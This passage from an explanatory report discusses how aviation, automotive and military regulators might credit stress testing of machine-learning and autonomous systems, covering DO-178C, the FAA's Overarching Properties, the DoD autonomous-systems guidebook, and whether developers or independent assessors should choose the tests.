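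Machine learning fits poorly into this scheme. A typical neural network performs the same kinds of multiplication and addition for every image, so a single test can run nearly all its code and reveal almost nothing about how it responds to other images. Engineers also cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. In a 2024 concept paper, the European aviation regulator EASA asks applicants to verify a trained model's robustness in adverse conditions. The paper is guidance for projects that EASA reviews, and applicants are left to propose suitable tests. NASA has also collected the kinds of evidence that a learned aircraft component would need, but mainly for networks that are trained beforehand and do not change in service.

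The FAA has explored a more general approach, called Overarching Properties, since 2016. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the three properties a product would need:

- Intent: the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the product carries out these functions correctly under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part that the intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

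Stress tests could provide evidence about all three properties. For example, a collision in which the software met every requirement would be evidence against intent. But the white paper describes the properties as too abstract to use directly, so developers and regulators would first have to agree on what evidence is enough.

### Certification credit for adaptive stress testing

A test earns certification credit if the authority accepts it as evidence that the developer has met an objective. Without this credit, adaptive stress testing may still help engineers find faults, but they must still do all the required tests. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software* (Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines how the method could earn credit under both DO-178C and the Overarching Properties. The paper considers where the method belongs in the development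 process, which objectives it could satisfy and which parts of it do not fit.

The researchers concluded that the method is useful for finding errors in complex aircraft software and appears to align with both approaches. They emphasise testing complete systems, because components that behave safely alone can fail together. Some of the researchers had developed the method themselves, and their cautious conclusion that it "appears to align" is not a regulator's decision to grant credit.

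The flight-plan experiment described earlier shows what credit might involve. If a written requirement limits the error in the program's stated turn lengths to 10 feet, each failing flight plan is a test of that requirement. Engineers can correct the program, keep the flight plan as a permanent test and record the link between the two. The other runs are harder to use because coverage under DO-178C has to come from tests based on requirements. Engineers cannot claim credit for a search merely because its thousands of runs happened to reach more of the code.

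Getting credit for a search that finds nothing is harder still, because the search program may have missed a fault. DO-178C requires developers to show that a tool is trustworthy enough if they use it to replace or reduce a required activity and do not check its output. *Beyond Tradition* (2023) lists separate documents for qualifying tools (DO-330) and for using formal methods (DO-333). Proofs therefore have their own guidance, while search methods have to follow the general rules for testing and tools.

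In a more modest and already familiar role, stress testing gives developers and reviewers specific failures to discuss. For example, *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues) describes simulated stress testing as one of several methods for analysing near collisions with ACAS X.

### Testing military systems

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives detailed advice on testing military systems that act physically and without continuous human control on land, in water, in the air or in space. It states that it is not a directive, and it does not cover commercial systems not intended for military use.

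The guidebook recommends several kinds of stress test, with separate sections on adversarial testing, automated searches for outliers and boundaries in a system's behaviour, and testing the paths that lead to failure. It also covers assurance cases, formal verification and runtime assurance, and matches each method to the problems it may help solve. Testing continues after the military has accepted a system because missions, software and surroundings can change.

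The guidebook is mainly for independent government test teams, so outsiders have a larger part in the testing than under most civilian rules. It notes that when a machine acts without an operator, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester, but it leaves the duties of particular organisations to other documents. Directive 3000.09, which is binding, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures.

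### Should developers choose their own stress tests?

Developers have good reasons to choose many of the tests themselves. They know which parts of the software are new, which sensor has caused trouble and which simplifications they made. They can also save and restore the simulator's state, inspect internal messages and run thousands of tests after every change. An outside tester who receives only the finished car may spend months finding weaknesses that its engineers already knew about.

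A fixed official list may contain tests that are irrelevant to a particular design and omit the ones that matter most. If the list is public, a developer can also tune the software to it. These drawbacks are arguments for the UN regulation's flexible approach.

But a developer may choose tests that its product is likely to pass, stop searching when the results look good, or leave awkward failures out of the safety case. All of this can happen without dishonesty. For example, engineers who overlooked crouching pedestrians when they designed the robot will probably overlook them again when they design the tests.

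On Boeing's 737 MAX, a flight-control function pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. US accident investigators found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted nose-down movements in a simulator but had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause them. The tests were harsher than ordinary flight, but they left out the many other warnings that the same fault would set off, and those warnings made the real emergency confusing.

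Secrecy makes such gaps harder to find. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep their source code and unrepaired security flaws secret, but outsiders cannot judge a search without knowing its disturbance model, its test oracle and how many failures the company discarded. The problem can also arise between companies. The British government and its vehicle approval agency have considered letting a supplier obtain approval for a driving system separately from the car. They think this could allow independent audits and reduce repeated assessments, but could also lead to withheld information and unclear legal responsibility.

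Independent testing also has drawbacks. An outside laboratory needs access to the simulator, time to learn the system and enough money to refuse an unreasonable deadline. If the developer selects and pays the laboratory, the laboratory may hesitate to report unfavorable results for fear of losing a regular customer. A government team avoids that pressure but may lack engineers who understand the newest software.

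The two approaches work well together if the developer does most of the searching and the assessor controls part of the final test. Suppose they agree on 100 families of stress tests, and the robot has a serious fault in ten of them. A developer who reports on 40 families it chose could avoid all ten, but an assessor who draws 20 at random has a 90% chance of including at least one faulty family. Euro NCAP similarly checks a random selection of manufacturers' predictions. The assessor should keep the draw secret until the developer has frozen the software version, and should see the record of earlier failures as well as the final results. The assessor also needs the right to add tests that the developer has never seen, because a draw from the list cannot include a family that both sides forgot.
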